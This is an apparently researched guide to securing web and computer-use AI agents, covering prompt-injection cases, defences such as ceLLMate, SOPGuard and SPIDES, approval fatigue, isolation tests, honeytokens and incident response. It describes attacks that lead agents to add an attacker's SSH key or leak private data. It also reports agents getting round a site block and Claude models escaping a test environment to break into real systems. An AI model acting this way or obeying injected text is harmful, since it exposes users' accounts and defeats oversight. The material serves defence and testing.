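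NIST is at an earlier stage. The paper Booth and colleagues published in February proposes a project and consists mostly of questions. It covers agents that a company runs itself and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. The August post draws on those comments to warn against five practices: sharing credentials, using long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under a user's local account, and relying too heavily on human approval.

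In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting login tokens from theft and misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the series on agents, followed on 27 October. NIST eventually plans to publish a practice guide with examples built in its own laboratory from commercial products. A company choosing accounts for an agent can now settle the principles from official advice, but it has to work out the settings for each website itself.

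### Moving from test accounts to real ones

Developers often object that they learn little from test accounts about how an agent will behave in production. Made-up support tickets are short and polite, while real ones come in several languages and may include a photograph of a receipt or earlier complaints pasted underneath. The agencies add that a model may behave differently when it appears to be under evaluation.

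Testing does have the limits the objection describes, but that doesn't mean the agent should start with write access to live records. The agencies recommend increasing an agent's access and independence in phases, using the results of each to decide whether to continue or go back. The help-desk agent could move through three phases.

In the test system, the agent sorts 200 made-up tickets, 40 of which contain injected instructions. The developers check for tickets sorted into the wrong category and for attempts to act outside the task, such as opening the user list. They also let the agent press every button it will later use, because this is the only phase in which issuing a refund twice doesn't cost any money.

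The agent then gets its read-only account in production. It reads tickets and records the category it would choose, while staff continue to sort them. This answers most of the objection, since the tickets are real and the agent can't change them. At 100 tickets a day, six working days give 600 comparisons. Suppose the agent agrees with staff on 570 and, among the other 30, never puts an urgent ticket in a category that staff would leave until later.

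That result is encouraging, but if the tickets are independent, zero serious errors in 600 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.5%, with 95% confidence. At 100 tickets a day, the company could still misplace an urgent one as often as every two days. It can run the comparison for longer, or make such errors easy to notice and reverse.

In the third phase, the owner adds only the permission to set a ticket's category. The agent starts with 20 tickets a day, and a member of staff checks each one. People still close tickets and reply to customers, because nobody can take back a message once a customer has read it. The assistant that removed someone from a gym's waiting list could make a change it couldn't reverse, and a narrower role would have prevented this.

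A new model, new instructions or a redesigned website can make the earlier results unreliable. After any of these changes, the owner should return the account to read-only access and repeat the comparison before restoring write access.

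## Limiting what a signed-in agent can do

Some tasks require an agent to sign in to a site where strangers can write. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to answer a bug report on GitLab, a site for storing and discussing code. The agent has to sign in to post a comment, and anyone may have written the report it reads. A virtual machine doesn't protect the signed-in account. Even if the account has a narrow role, the agent can usually change its settings, including the SSH keys that let a computer read and change the account's code without a password. If the agent follows instructions in the bug report to add an attacker's key, the attacker gets the account's access to the code.

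Telling the model to be careful does not reliably stop attacks. Hossen told the agent in its prompt that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise an approval, but 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded with Claude Haiku 4.5. Researchers and browser makers have therefore built controls that check the agent's actions from outside the model.

### Why rules on clicks and addresses fail

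Useful rules about clicks are hard to write. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent click only at the point 246, 1023. That point might open a message on one page and delete an account on another, and the layout changes with screen size. Computer scientists call this mismatch between what a rule is meant to achieve and what it can check a semantic gap.

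Checking the button's label is not much better, because the page's author chooses the label. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a test page with a button marked "Save draft" that sent $5,000 to an attacker.

Rules that block web addresses can fail too. An attack on OpenAI's Operator agent used text in a public bug report to instruct the agent to collect the user's private email address from Hacker News, a discussion site where the user was signed in, and send it to the attacker. Barring the agent from navigating to Hacker News may not prevent such an attack. When Meng and colleagues tried this kind of restriction on an open-source agent, the agent searched for the blocked site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. The rule blocked the agent's "navigate" command, but clicking a link can open the same page.

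A browser can close that gap by checking every page load, whatever caused it. But address rules still can't distinguish reading a page from deleting something on it. Google engineers ran into this problem with an experimental proposal in November 2026 to add agent permissions to WebDriver BiDi, a standard for controlling browsers from other software. A user could let an agent search a shopping site but keep it off an external payment site. According to IT之家's *谷歌拟给浏览器AI加道“权限锁”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the proposal, the design can't identify what each button does, so an agent could still press "Delete" on an allowed site.

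### How data leaves through an allowed site

An agent that is allowed to post on a site can post something it shouldn't. If the programmer's agent has read a password in a private project, it can put that password in a public comment on the same GitLab site. A list of allowed sites that includes GitLab won't prevent this, nor will a rule that allows comments.

One way to limit a signed-in agent is to track where its data came from. Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, which applies the same-origin policy to the agent. It labels everything the agent reads with the page's origin and carries that label to whatever the model writes from it. When the agent tries to enter labelled text on a page with a different origin, SOPGuard stops and asks the user. In their tests, it prevented every unauthorised transfer between sites and increased running time by 2.07% to 5.79%.

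SOPGuard doesn't protect data that stays within one site. In a test that Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *SPIDES*, a private message on a social network contained an instruction for the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. Both pages had the same origin, so SOPGuard never prompted for approval, and the address became public in all 25 runs.

SOPGuard also interrupts harmless work. One task was to check a discount on one site against the normal price on another, which required the agent to carry the product's name across. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, 33 times in total.

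### ceLLMate's rules on web requests

Meng and colleagues' system, ceLLMate, checks the requests the browser sends to a website. The browser normally has to send a request before anything changes on the site's server, and that request is much easier to interpret than the agent's click. On GitLab, for example, a POST request (the type that submits data) to an address ending in `/user_settings/ssh_keys` adds an SSH key, whichever button or link led to it.

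Limiting an agent's actions first requires a record of what each request does, which the researchers call an agent sitemap and expect each website's developers to publish. Each entry gives the type of request, its address and a plain name for the action, such as "ViewCart" or "PlaceOrder". The developers, or a third party such as a company's administrator, then write policies that allow an action, deny it, or allow it on a condition.

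ceLLMate chooses among these policies for each task:

1. A language model reads the user's request and predicts which sites the task needs.
2. For each site, the model picks the smallest set of policies that would let the agent finish, and fills in any values, such as a price limit.
3. The user sees the policies in a dialog and can change them.
4. The policies stay fixed while the agent works, unless the user updates them.

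The model that makes these choices receives only the user's request and the list of policies, so text on a web page can't cause it to grant more access. If the user doesn't name a site, as in "buy a coffee maker," ceLLMate grants no access. "Buy a coffee maker on Amazon" is specific enough.

#### The SSH key and the purchase cap

In the GitLab example, the task needs policies for reading and writing bug reports, or "issues". Suppose hostile text sends the agent to the settings page, where it pastes in the attacker's SSH key and clicks "Add key". ceLLMate matches the browser's request to the action of adding a key and blocks it before it reaches GitLab, because no active policy allows that action. The result is the same regardless of how the agent found the page or what the button said.

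A purchase cap is harder to enforce. A user might ask the agent to check out on Amazon if the total is under $50. ceLLMate then activates a policy that allows "PlaceOrder" up to that amount. The order request doesn't contain the total, so ceLLMate reads it from the checkout page and stores it until the agent places the order.

The agent could still spend $98 by placing two $49 orders, so ceLLMate can also count orders and allow only one. ceLLMate may also check an old total if the agent raises the quantity and orders before the page has updated. Amazon prevents this by disabling the checkout button until the new total appears. For other sites, the researchers slow the agent down so that each change can take effect before the next action.

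#### Evaluation

The researchers tested how well models chose policies for 209 tasks from shopping, travel and code-hosting sites. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each chose exactly the right set of policies more than 94% of the time in every category. The models did worse when they also had to fill in values. On the 32 shopping tasks that needed a value, Gemini got both the policies and the values right 81% of the time, the lowest rate, and Claude did so 97% of the time, the highest.

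Some errors only stop the agent from finishing its task, as when a model left out permission to rename a list. Others give the agent too much permission or the wrong permission. When asked to add a sofa under $300 to a wishlist, a model chose the policy for adding items to a shopping cart. The user can correct such a mistake in the dialog, but only if they notice it.

The researchers tested ceLLMate end to end with WASP, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on web agents. WASP's attacks rarely succeeded against the models they tried, so they assumed the attacker already had full control of the agent. They wrote scripts for WASP's 12 attacker goals on GitLab, including stealing access tokens, deleting projects and adding an SSH key. ceLLMate blocked all 12 with only the policies for reading and writing issues active.

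This is good evidence that the enforcement works, but only on a single site and against goals that the policies clearly forbade. It doesn't measure how often ceLLMate would interfere with a real agent's work.

ceLLMate adds little delay. A sequence of 11 page visits on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without it. The sequence took 7.25% longer with a sitemap of 100 entries and 15% longer with 300. Even the 15% increase adds only about a fifth of a second per page, much less than a model usually takes to choose an action.

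#### Limits

ceLLMate doesn't track data. If a policy lets the agent comment on issues, ceLLMate doesn't examine what the comment says, so the agent can still post a password there. Its authors chose to leave data flow out, and they suggest finer policies or additional defences for attacks that use only permitted actions.

ceLLMate also depends on websites to provide accurate sitemaps and update them whenever the relevant requests change. Where an entry is missing or wrong, ceLLMate offers no more protection than the user had before. It also doesn't interpret WebSockets, a type of continuous connection that some live features use. The prototype is a Chrome extension, so another extension that alters web requests could interfere with it.

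Meng and colleagues argue that developers already publish similar files, such as `robots.txt`, which guides search engines. However, *Prismata* (2026), which proposes a different defence for web agents, argues that mapping a site's elements to their meanings by hand does not scale. It also warns that a system that works out its rules from the page is vulnerable to the attack it is meant to stop.

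The objection is strong for a general assistant that might visit any site, but weaker for a company whose agent uses three sites, because ceLLMate lets an administrator supply the sitemap. The researchers wrote one by hand for 51 GitLab functions, a manageable amount of work for a site the company uses every day.

### SPIDES and information-flow control

SPIDES, which researchers from Microsoft and two European institutes published in October 2026, tracks the data that ceLLMate does not. It uses information-flow control, an approach from the 1970s in which software labels each piece of data and checks the labels before the data goes anywhere.

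Each piece of a page gets two labels. The integrity label records whether the site's operator vouches for the text. The confidentiality label lists who may read it. On a shop's page, the product's price is trusted and public, a customer's review is untrusted and public, and the user's saved card number is trusted but readable only by the user and the shop.

The user lists the sites whose operators they trust, and those operators add the labels to their pages. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public. This assumes that the user has accounts only on trusted sites, so other sites hold nothing private.

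The agent at first sees only trusted, public text. In place of the review and the card number, it sees placeholders such as `[var_2]`. It can handle a placeholder in three ways:

- It can pass the placeholder along unread, for example by entering it in a form. SPIDES fills in the real text and checks its labels.
- It can ask a second model to process the hidden text. That model can't take any actions, and its answer comes back as another placeholder.
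- It can reveal the text. From then on, SPIDES treats everything the agent does as possibly influenced by it.

SPIDES then applies a rule to each action. Clicking, submitting a form or opening a page on a trusted site might use the user's account, so SPIDES allows these actions only if no untrusted text could have influenced them. Typing into a form without submitting it, or acting on an untrusted site, mainly risks giving away data, so SPIDES allows these if no untrusted text was involved or if the receiving site is allowed to read the data. It asks the user to approve anything else and always blocks tools that run arbitrary code in the browser.

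In the recovery-email attack, SPIDES treated everything after the hostile message as untrusted. It let the agent type the address into the profile, because the same site already had the address, but blocked the click on "Save changes". The address stayed private in all 25 runs. In the discount check, SPIDES needed no approval in 21 of 25 runs.

#### Results and cost

To test SPIDES, Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed a very strong attacker, so in most attacks the test software replaced a model's choice with the attacker's as soon as hostile text reached the model. The attack rates therefore measure how well each defence contains a compromised agent, not how often the models would be fooled.

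| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | SOPGuard | SPIDES | Tasks completed: no defence | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 57.9% | 0% | 91.1% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.0% | 58.2% | 0% | 88.2% | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.5% | 53.2% | 0% | 58.2% | 67.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.8% | 65.7% | 0% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.5% | 73.2% | 0% | 88.9% | 82.1% |

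SPIDES lowered task success by between 5 and 11 percentage points for three of the models. Claude Opus 5.5 did better with it, partly because Anthropic's safety filters had blocked some tasks that contained passwords or phishing messages. SPIDES hid that text from the main model, so some of those tasks went ahead.

Model use cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence. SPIDES also prompted for approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task, compared with 0.22 times for SOPGuard. At 50 tasks a day, someone would have to answer 92 SPIDES prompts.

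The result of zero successful attacks depends on the user's approval decisions, and the researchers simulated an ideal user who approved every harmless request and refused every dangerous one. SPIDES guarantees that hostile text can't cause an action on the user's account without approval, but a user who clicks "approve" by habit can still let an attack through.

#### Limits

SPIDES relies on websites even more than ceLLMate does, because each site's operator has to label parts of each page and keep the labels correct as the page changes. The researchers compare these labels to the accessibility information that many sites already provide for screen readers. If an operator mistakenly marks customer reviews as trusted, an instruction injected into a review can take effect.

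The labels list readers by website, not by individual person. SPIDES therefore can't distinguish a private note from a public post on the same site by their readers alone. In the recovery-email attack, it prevented the leak by stopping the final click. Many document editors save text as the user types, so there is no final click to stop.

SPIDES also permits leaks caused by the model's own mistakes. If no untrusted text was involved, the agent may send private data to any site, whereas SOPGuard would ask first if the data was going to a different site. SPIDES works with agents that read a page's text and structure, so a developer whose agent works from screenshots can't use it as it stands.

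### Site permissions in Claude and Chrome

Products that people can use today mostly set limits by website and ask for approval of certain actions. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for the company's browser extension:

- "Manually approve" asks before each action, or in an older version of the side panel, asks the user to approve a plan that lists the sites Claude will visit.
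- "Automatically approve" has Claude review each action for safety. It blocks those it considers unsafe and sometimes asks the user. This is the default in the newer side panel.
- "Skip all approvals" neither asks nor checks.

A user can allow Claude to take one action or always allow its actions on a site. Even with permanent permission, Claude asks before it downloads a file, enters sensitive information or grants an authorisation. Such authorisations would include the application approvals in Hossen's attacks.

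Anthropic also lists actions that Claude may never take in the browser, including making purchases, creating accounts, deleting things permanently and following instructions from emails or web content. No ordinary software rule can enforce the ban on following such instructions, because software can't determine why the model chose an action, so at least part of the list depends on the model's judgement. On Team and Enterprise plans, administrators can set lists of allowed and blocked sites that override users' choices. These site lists are the firmest of Anthropic's controls, but they don't limit what Claude does on an allowed site.

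Google has designed a more detailed restriction for the agent in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of sites for each task. The agent may read sites in the first set, and may also click and type on sites in the second. For example, if a user wants to add a recipe's ingredients to a grocery order, the recipe site can be read-only while the grocery site is writable. The browser can withhold everything else from the model, including adverts in frames from unrelated sites.

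Before the agent visits a new site, a separate model decides whether the site is relevant to the task. A similar model, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic, can veto any action. Neither sees the text of web pages, so a hostile page can't give them instructions directly. Chrome also lets the agent write only known public web addresses, because an agent could otherwise leak a secret by including it in an address.

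This design limits where stolen data can go, but not what the agent does on a writable site, such as the user's webmail. Meng and colleagues make the same criticism, calling Google's two levels of access coarse.

Parker says the first version tracked only the writable set, so the limit on reading was not yet in place in December 2025. That fits Roesner and Kohlbrenner's finding a few weeks later that Chrome's agent could still read across sites.

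Chrome asks the user before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites, signs in with a saved password, or takes a step such as paying or sending a message. The first check uses a fixed list of sites. For payments and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause", which suggests that Google doesn't expect to catch every case. When Google brought the feature to paying users in India in October 2026, it still required approval for sensitive actions and warned that web pages could manipulate the agent, according to Kanchwala, in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*

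### What a person can judge from an approval prompt

All of these systems eventually prompt a person for a response. The response is useful only if the prompt shows what will happen, but many prompts repeat the page's own description of it.

Irshad and colleagues tested approval prompts using 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. Without prompts, 78% of attacks succeeded, and a prompt based on the button's label only reduced that to 72%. For the disguised transfer, the prompt described the action as "Save draft", which matched the user's request. No attack succeeded with the researchers' alternative, which takes the recipient, amount and destination from the form that the browser is about to submit and displays them outside the web page, where the page can't change them. It also checks the form again at the moment of sending, which stopped a page that showed the right payee for approval and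 then substituted another.

The approver in these tests was a program that refused everything the prompt marked as high risk. The zero shows that the prompt contained the necessary information, but it doesn't show that people would read it.

Some harmful actions look harmless even when the approval prompt is accurate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the full invoice records into a file. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient and file name are both fine, but the prompt doesn't mention that the agent copied the full records into the file.

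The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and showed each one 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each group of 20 saw a different prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
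| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped. Stating the consequence may have helped more than listing the same facts in a log, but the groups were small and the difference could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also knew their job was to judge requests, and half of the requests they saw were dangerous. Someone who sees one bad request in a thousand is likely to be less alert.

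### Approval fatigue

People stop reading approval prompts when they see too many. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. The best measurements of it come from coding agents, whose prompts show commands instead of browser actions.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this rate alone is little evidence that users approve carelessly. Anthropic had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study measured. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

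Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands and didn't get worse as the session went on. The company published these results to support making automatic approval the default, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Even so, those factors don't easily explain such a large gap between the testers and the check. The check still missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

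Other studies help explain why people approve so much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals can reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to keep working. Vendors should therefore be wary of treating past approvals as evidence of what the user wants.

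Watching the agent is not a dependable substitute for prompts. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the browser window, and they often missed actions because the page changed quickly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in interviews with 12 people that users often don't notice when their supervision lapses.

Approval prompts work better when they are rare and concern a decision the user understands. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. For a browser agent, this favours agreeing on the sites and permitted actions before work begins, then asking again only before an irreversible action.

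### Comparing the controls

The next table compares the controls when they work as designed. Hossen's check, in the third row, runs on the website's server. Before the agent starts, the website receives a list of the authorisations that the user's task includes, and rejects any others.

| Control | What it guarantees | What it costs | Who must adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site lists and site permissions | The agent stays off other sites | Some blocked tasks | The browser or extension maker; administrators set the lists |
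| ceLLMate | Requests that the policies forbid don't reach the site | 7.25% to 15% more page-loading time | Websites or administrators, and the user's browser |
| Hossen's check | The site grants no access that the task didn't name | A list for each task | The website |
| SOPGuard | Data doesn't move between sites without approval | 2.07% to 5.79% more running time, and some prompts | The browser maker |
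| SPIDES | Untrusted text can't cause an account action without approval | About twice the model cost, and 1.84 prompts per completed task | Websites and the agent's developer |
| Automatic review by a model | Nothing, though it stops many bad actions | Extra model use | The agent's developer |
| Approval by a person | Nothing | Time and attention | The user |

The strongest guarantees require websites to cooperate, and websites have little reason to do so until many of their customers use agents. A browser maker can introduce site permissions without their help, but these permissions can't separate a harmless action from a harmful one on the same site.

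A company can restrict its own agents without waiting for the rest of the web. For the programmer's agent, an administrator could limit the browser to GitLab and write a short sitemap that allows only reading issues and posting comments. This would block actions involving the SSH key or access tokens, as well as the deletion of projects, without asking anyone for approval. The remaining risk is that the agent posts a secret in a comment. The administrator can reduce it by giving the agent's account access only to projects without secrets and by having the programmer read each comment before it is posted, which one person can do carefully at a few comments a day.

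## Testing the isolation and responding when it fails

A mistyped allowlist or a leftover browser profile may cause no error message while the agent completes its tasks as usual. A reviewer can find such faults by trying to cross each boundary before an attacker does. Specialists also make isolation mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described Claude models that reached the internet from, or while interacting with, an outside company's test environment, and then broke into three organisations' real systems.

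### Checks before, during and after a run

These checks assume a container like the one in the invoice example. A script can run most of them in a few seconds and block the task from starting if one fails.

| When | Check | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Before | List all cookies before the browser opens a page | None, or only those of a login saved for this task |
| Before | List the container's shared folders and volumes from the host | Only the export folder |
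| Before | Read the environment variables of the container and the browser | No keys or passwords in either |
| During | Open an allowed site | It loads |
| During | Open an unlisted site through the proxy, then directly | Both attempts fail |
| During | Try an internal host by both routes | Both attempts fail |
| During | Try the metadata address, 169.254.169.254, by both routes | The metadata service never answers |
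| During | Look up an outside host name from inside the container | No result |
| After | List containers, networks and volumes on the host | Nothing from this run |
| After | Look in the next session for markers left in this one | None |
| After | Open the account's list of active sessions on the site | The agent's session is gone |

The table includes an allowed site because every other network check passes when the network is broken. For the same reason, the internal host should be one that is reachable from an ordinary office computer. An error message from the metadata service, even "unauthorized", counts as a failure because the request reached the service.

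Host name lookups need their own check because a program can leak data by putting it in the name it looks up, such as `secret.attacker.example`. The attacker's name server records the lookup even if no connection follows. Ghifiardi (2026) found in *Optional Traps* that Docker's network settings did not reliably block outbound traffic from one container in a security experiment. On Google Cloud, the container could still look up public names, and Ghifiardi concluded that blocking these lookups required a rule on the host.

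For the marker check, the reviewer signs in to a test site and leaves a recognisable word in a cookie, page storage, the download folder and the clipboard. After the run ends, the reviewer starts another and searches for the word. The reviewer then repeats the check, this time killing the program halfway through a task, because clean-up code often runs only when a task finishes normally.

### Decoy credentials

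A decoy credential, or honeytoken, is a fake key or login that no legitimate task needs, so an attempt to use it suggests an intrusion. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating honeytokens, lists fake accounts, files and database records as other types. It also describes Canarytokens, an online service that supplies web addresses and documents with built-in alarms.

Ghifiardi tested decoys against small AI models that attacked a mock records service. In an exploratory run, the agent ignored every decoy. A debugging page leaked a real key, and the agent used it to export the protected records in six requests. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another model, 20 in each of three set-ups:

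| Set-up | Sessions in which the agent exported records | Sessions in which the service cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging page leaks the real key | 20 | 0 |
| Debugging page removed | 0 | 0 |
| Debugging page returns a decoy key | 0 | 19 |

Removing the real key prevented the theft. The decoy added only detection, which is still useful because without the decoy nothing identified the attacker. The results also show that an attacker with an easier route will ignore a fake key in an unlikely place, so the decoy belongs where a real secret would normally be, such as the cloud credentials file in the agent's home directory. The decoy should have no permissions, and each environment should have a different one so that an alarm identifies which environment leaked.

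An outbound allowlist can prevent a decoy key from triggering its alert. If the agent tries the key from inside the container, the proxy blocks the request before it reaches the service. The engineer should therefore also set an alarm on the proxy for attempts to reach that service.

An alarm does not prove that an attack has occurred. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes decoy tools with names such as `admin_shell` and treats any call to one as a confirmed injection, reasoning that no harmless task leads there. But in one of Ghifiardi's runs, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key fetched the debugging page, chose the decoy key instead and lost its access. A reversible response, such as pausing the agent until someone has reviewed the alarm, is therefore better than deleting its environment. The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence that no attack has occurred, since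 *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that attacking agents can sometimes recognise decoy systems.

### Test pages with embedded instructions

A reviewer can test whether the model follows injected text by placing harmless instructions on a page the company controls. For the invoice agent, the page could be a copy of the supplier's site with made-up invoices, one of which includes an instruction to open `check.company.example/a17` before continuing. That address only records the visit.

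Each injected instruction should have its own address, so that the reviewer can tell from the log which one the agent followed. The reviewer can put some instructions in visible notes and others in PDFs or white text on a white background, and can vary the requested action from opening an address to changing a setting. The agent passes if it finishes the real task and never attempts the injected one. If it tries to open the address and the proxy blocks the request, the allowlist has worked but the model has failed, and the reviewer should record both results.

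The boundaries also need a test that doesn't depend on the model. A script can simulate a fully compromised agent by trying to upload a file to an unlisted site, open a local file and change the account's email address. Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate in much the same way. All of this testing should use test accounts.

### What a clean result supports

Suppose the agent obeys an injected instruction in a fraction p of the tasks that contain one, and the tasks are independent. The chance of n clean runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is approximately 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising this rule in 1983.

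So after 100 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. The next table gives exact bounds and shows what each would mean in practice.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 100 exposed tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. At a 1% failure rate, the chance of no failures in 100 exposed tasks is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. A task is exposed only if the agent reads an attacker's text during it. If that happens in one task out of 50, an agent that does 50 tasks a day will take 100 days to reach 100 exposed tasks.

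An attack success rate near 1% is realistic for a browser agent from late 2025. Anthropic measured 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with safeguards on, against an attacker who had 100 attempts in each environment. Newer models have lower rates, so a company needs more runs to measure them. Kaur calculates that a tester needs 138 trials without a successful attack to halve the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5%, and 458 to reduce them tenfold.

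The count is meaningful only if the tester would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, raises the same concern about drug trials that report no side effects, because the researchers may not have looked for them thoroughly. An agent that copies data into an ordinary form field may leave nothing in the proxy's log, so the tester should compare the test account's final state with its expected state.

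The 3/n rule applies to the model, whose behaviour varies from run to run, so repeated runs are most useful for testing injected instructions. A proxy that blocks an unlisted host will block it every time, so one run of the network checks is good evidence, but they need repeating after each change to the image, the allowlist or the host machine.

### Why attackers break the independence assumption

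*Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), which derives the repeated-run formula for AI agents, warns that a constant failure rate is only an assumption, because an attacker's progress carries over from one run to the next. An attacker who learns that instructions hidden in white text fail will try putting them in a calendar invitation. Once an instruction works, the attacker can send it to a thousand inboxes, and many agents that run the same model may fail on the same day.

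Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows that attacks can succeed much more often in some scenarios than in others. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, after training on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. With Anthropic's injection detection on, 2.05% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 39 scenarios. It did so in only 18, so some scenarios were much more vulnerable than the average suggests, while the other 22 resisted every attempt. Without the detection, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 31 scenarios.

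Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on their target or make so many attempts, but it also warns that tests with a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. The results depend on which attacks are in the set. On Gray Swan's injection test, Claude Opus 5's failure rate over 15 attempts was 2.0% in the July figures The Decoder reported. It was 4.8% in September, after the test gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks and Anthropic changed some of the conditions. A company should add new attacks to its test pages and treat its old results as an estimate of how the agent handles old attacks.

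### Signs of failure in the logs

Most signs of a compromised agent are ordinary events that nobody planned, so the reviewer's job is to find someone who can explain each one.

| Sign | Where to look | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in from the wrong place or at the wrong time | The site's and identity provider's sign-in logs | The proxy has a new address |
| New user, access key or second factor | The admin console's audit log | A colleague's planned change |
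| New application permission | The identity provider's list of connected applications | A tool the company has approved |
| Mail-forwarding rule or filter | Mailbox settings | Cover for a holiday |
| New scheduled task or saved instruction | The agent's configuration and the host | A software update |
| Action under a person's name while that person was away | The audit log, compared with calendar and screen-lock records | A scheduled job, or a different time zone in the log |

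Suspicious sign-ins are much easier to spot on an agent account than on an administrator's, because the agent should connect only from the company's proxy during scheduled runs, while an administrator travels, uses a phone and works late. The sign-in check misses an attacker who acts through the agent's own browser, but the other signs can still appear because the attacker usually wants access that outlasts the session.

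A forwarding rule is easy to miss because the mailbox keeps working normally while copies go elsewhere. The security company Guardz tells administrators to look for forwarding filters and delete them. Before deleting one, the investigator should record its destination address and creation time, which help establish what the attacker received.

### Microsoft's guidance on OpenClaw

In February 2026, Microsoft published security guidance on OpenClaw. It describes the program as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and says that it does not belong on an ordinary work or personal computer. Users can install add-ons called skills, many of them from a public registry named ClawHub. Microsoft outlines a plausible attack in five steps:

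1. An attacker publishes a malicious skill on ClawHub, sometimes disguised as a useful tool.
2. A developer installs it, or the agent does so without asking anyone.
3. The skill's code reads the agent's tokens and settings, and may change its saved instructions.
4. The attacker uses the tokens through normal interfaces, so the activity resembles legitimate automation.
5. The attacker keeps access through settings, such as a new application permission, a scheduled task or a tool that no longer needs approval.

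This scenario does not describe a specific incident, although Microsoft notes public reports of malicious skills in such registries. Deleting the skill after the fifth step would remove the attacker's code but leave the new permission in place. An attacker can also post instructions in a feed that many agents read on a schedule, without using a skill.

Microsoft says that not using OpenClaw may be the right decision for most organisations. For those that do use it, Microsoft recommends a dedicated virtual machine or a separate physical computer, accounts created only for the agent and without special privileges, and non-sensitive data. Staff should regularly review the agent's saved instructions for new rules and newly trusted sources.

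The guidance includes searches to run in Microsoft's security products. They detect new applications with powerful permissions, and cases where OpenClaw starts a command shell, runs a download tool or opens a port. Several searches identify the agent by names such as "openclaw" in the program or command, so they would miss a renamed copy. The company still needs the register of agents that the Australian Signals Directorate recommends.

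Microsoft advises reinstalling regularly, and immediately after any abnormal behaviour. A backup of OpenClaw's workspace folder preserves the agent's working state without its credentials, while a backup of the whole `.openclaw` directory includes them. Either backup could contain instructions that an attacker planted, so whoever restores one should choose a copy from before the compromise and read its saved instructions before restoring it.

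### The response, in order

When a check fails in production or an alarm goes off, the order of the response steps matters. For example, an attacker with a live session in a mailbox could read a new password sent there.

1. Stop the agent. Cancel the task and any scheduled ones, disconnect the environment from the network and pause it. Don't delete it yet, because its memory and files may show what happened.
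2. Revoke its sessions and refresh tokens. A refresh token lets an application obtain new access without another login. Disable the account first so that nobody can sign in again during the clean-up.
3. Remove access that the agent or attacker created. This includes users, keys, second factors, application permissions, forwarding rules and scheduled tasks. Search from the time the agent could first have read the hostile text, which may be weeks before the alarm.
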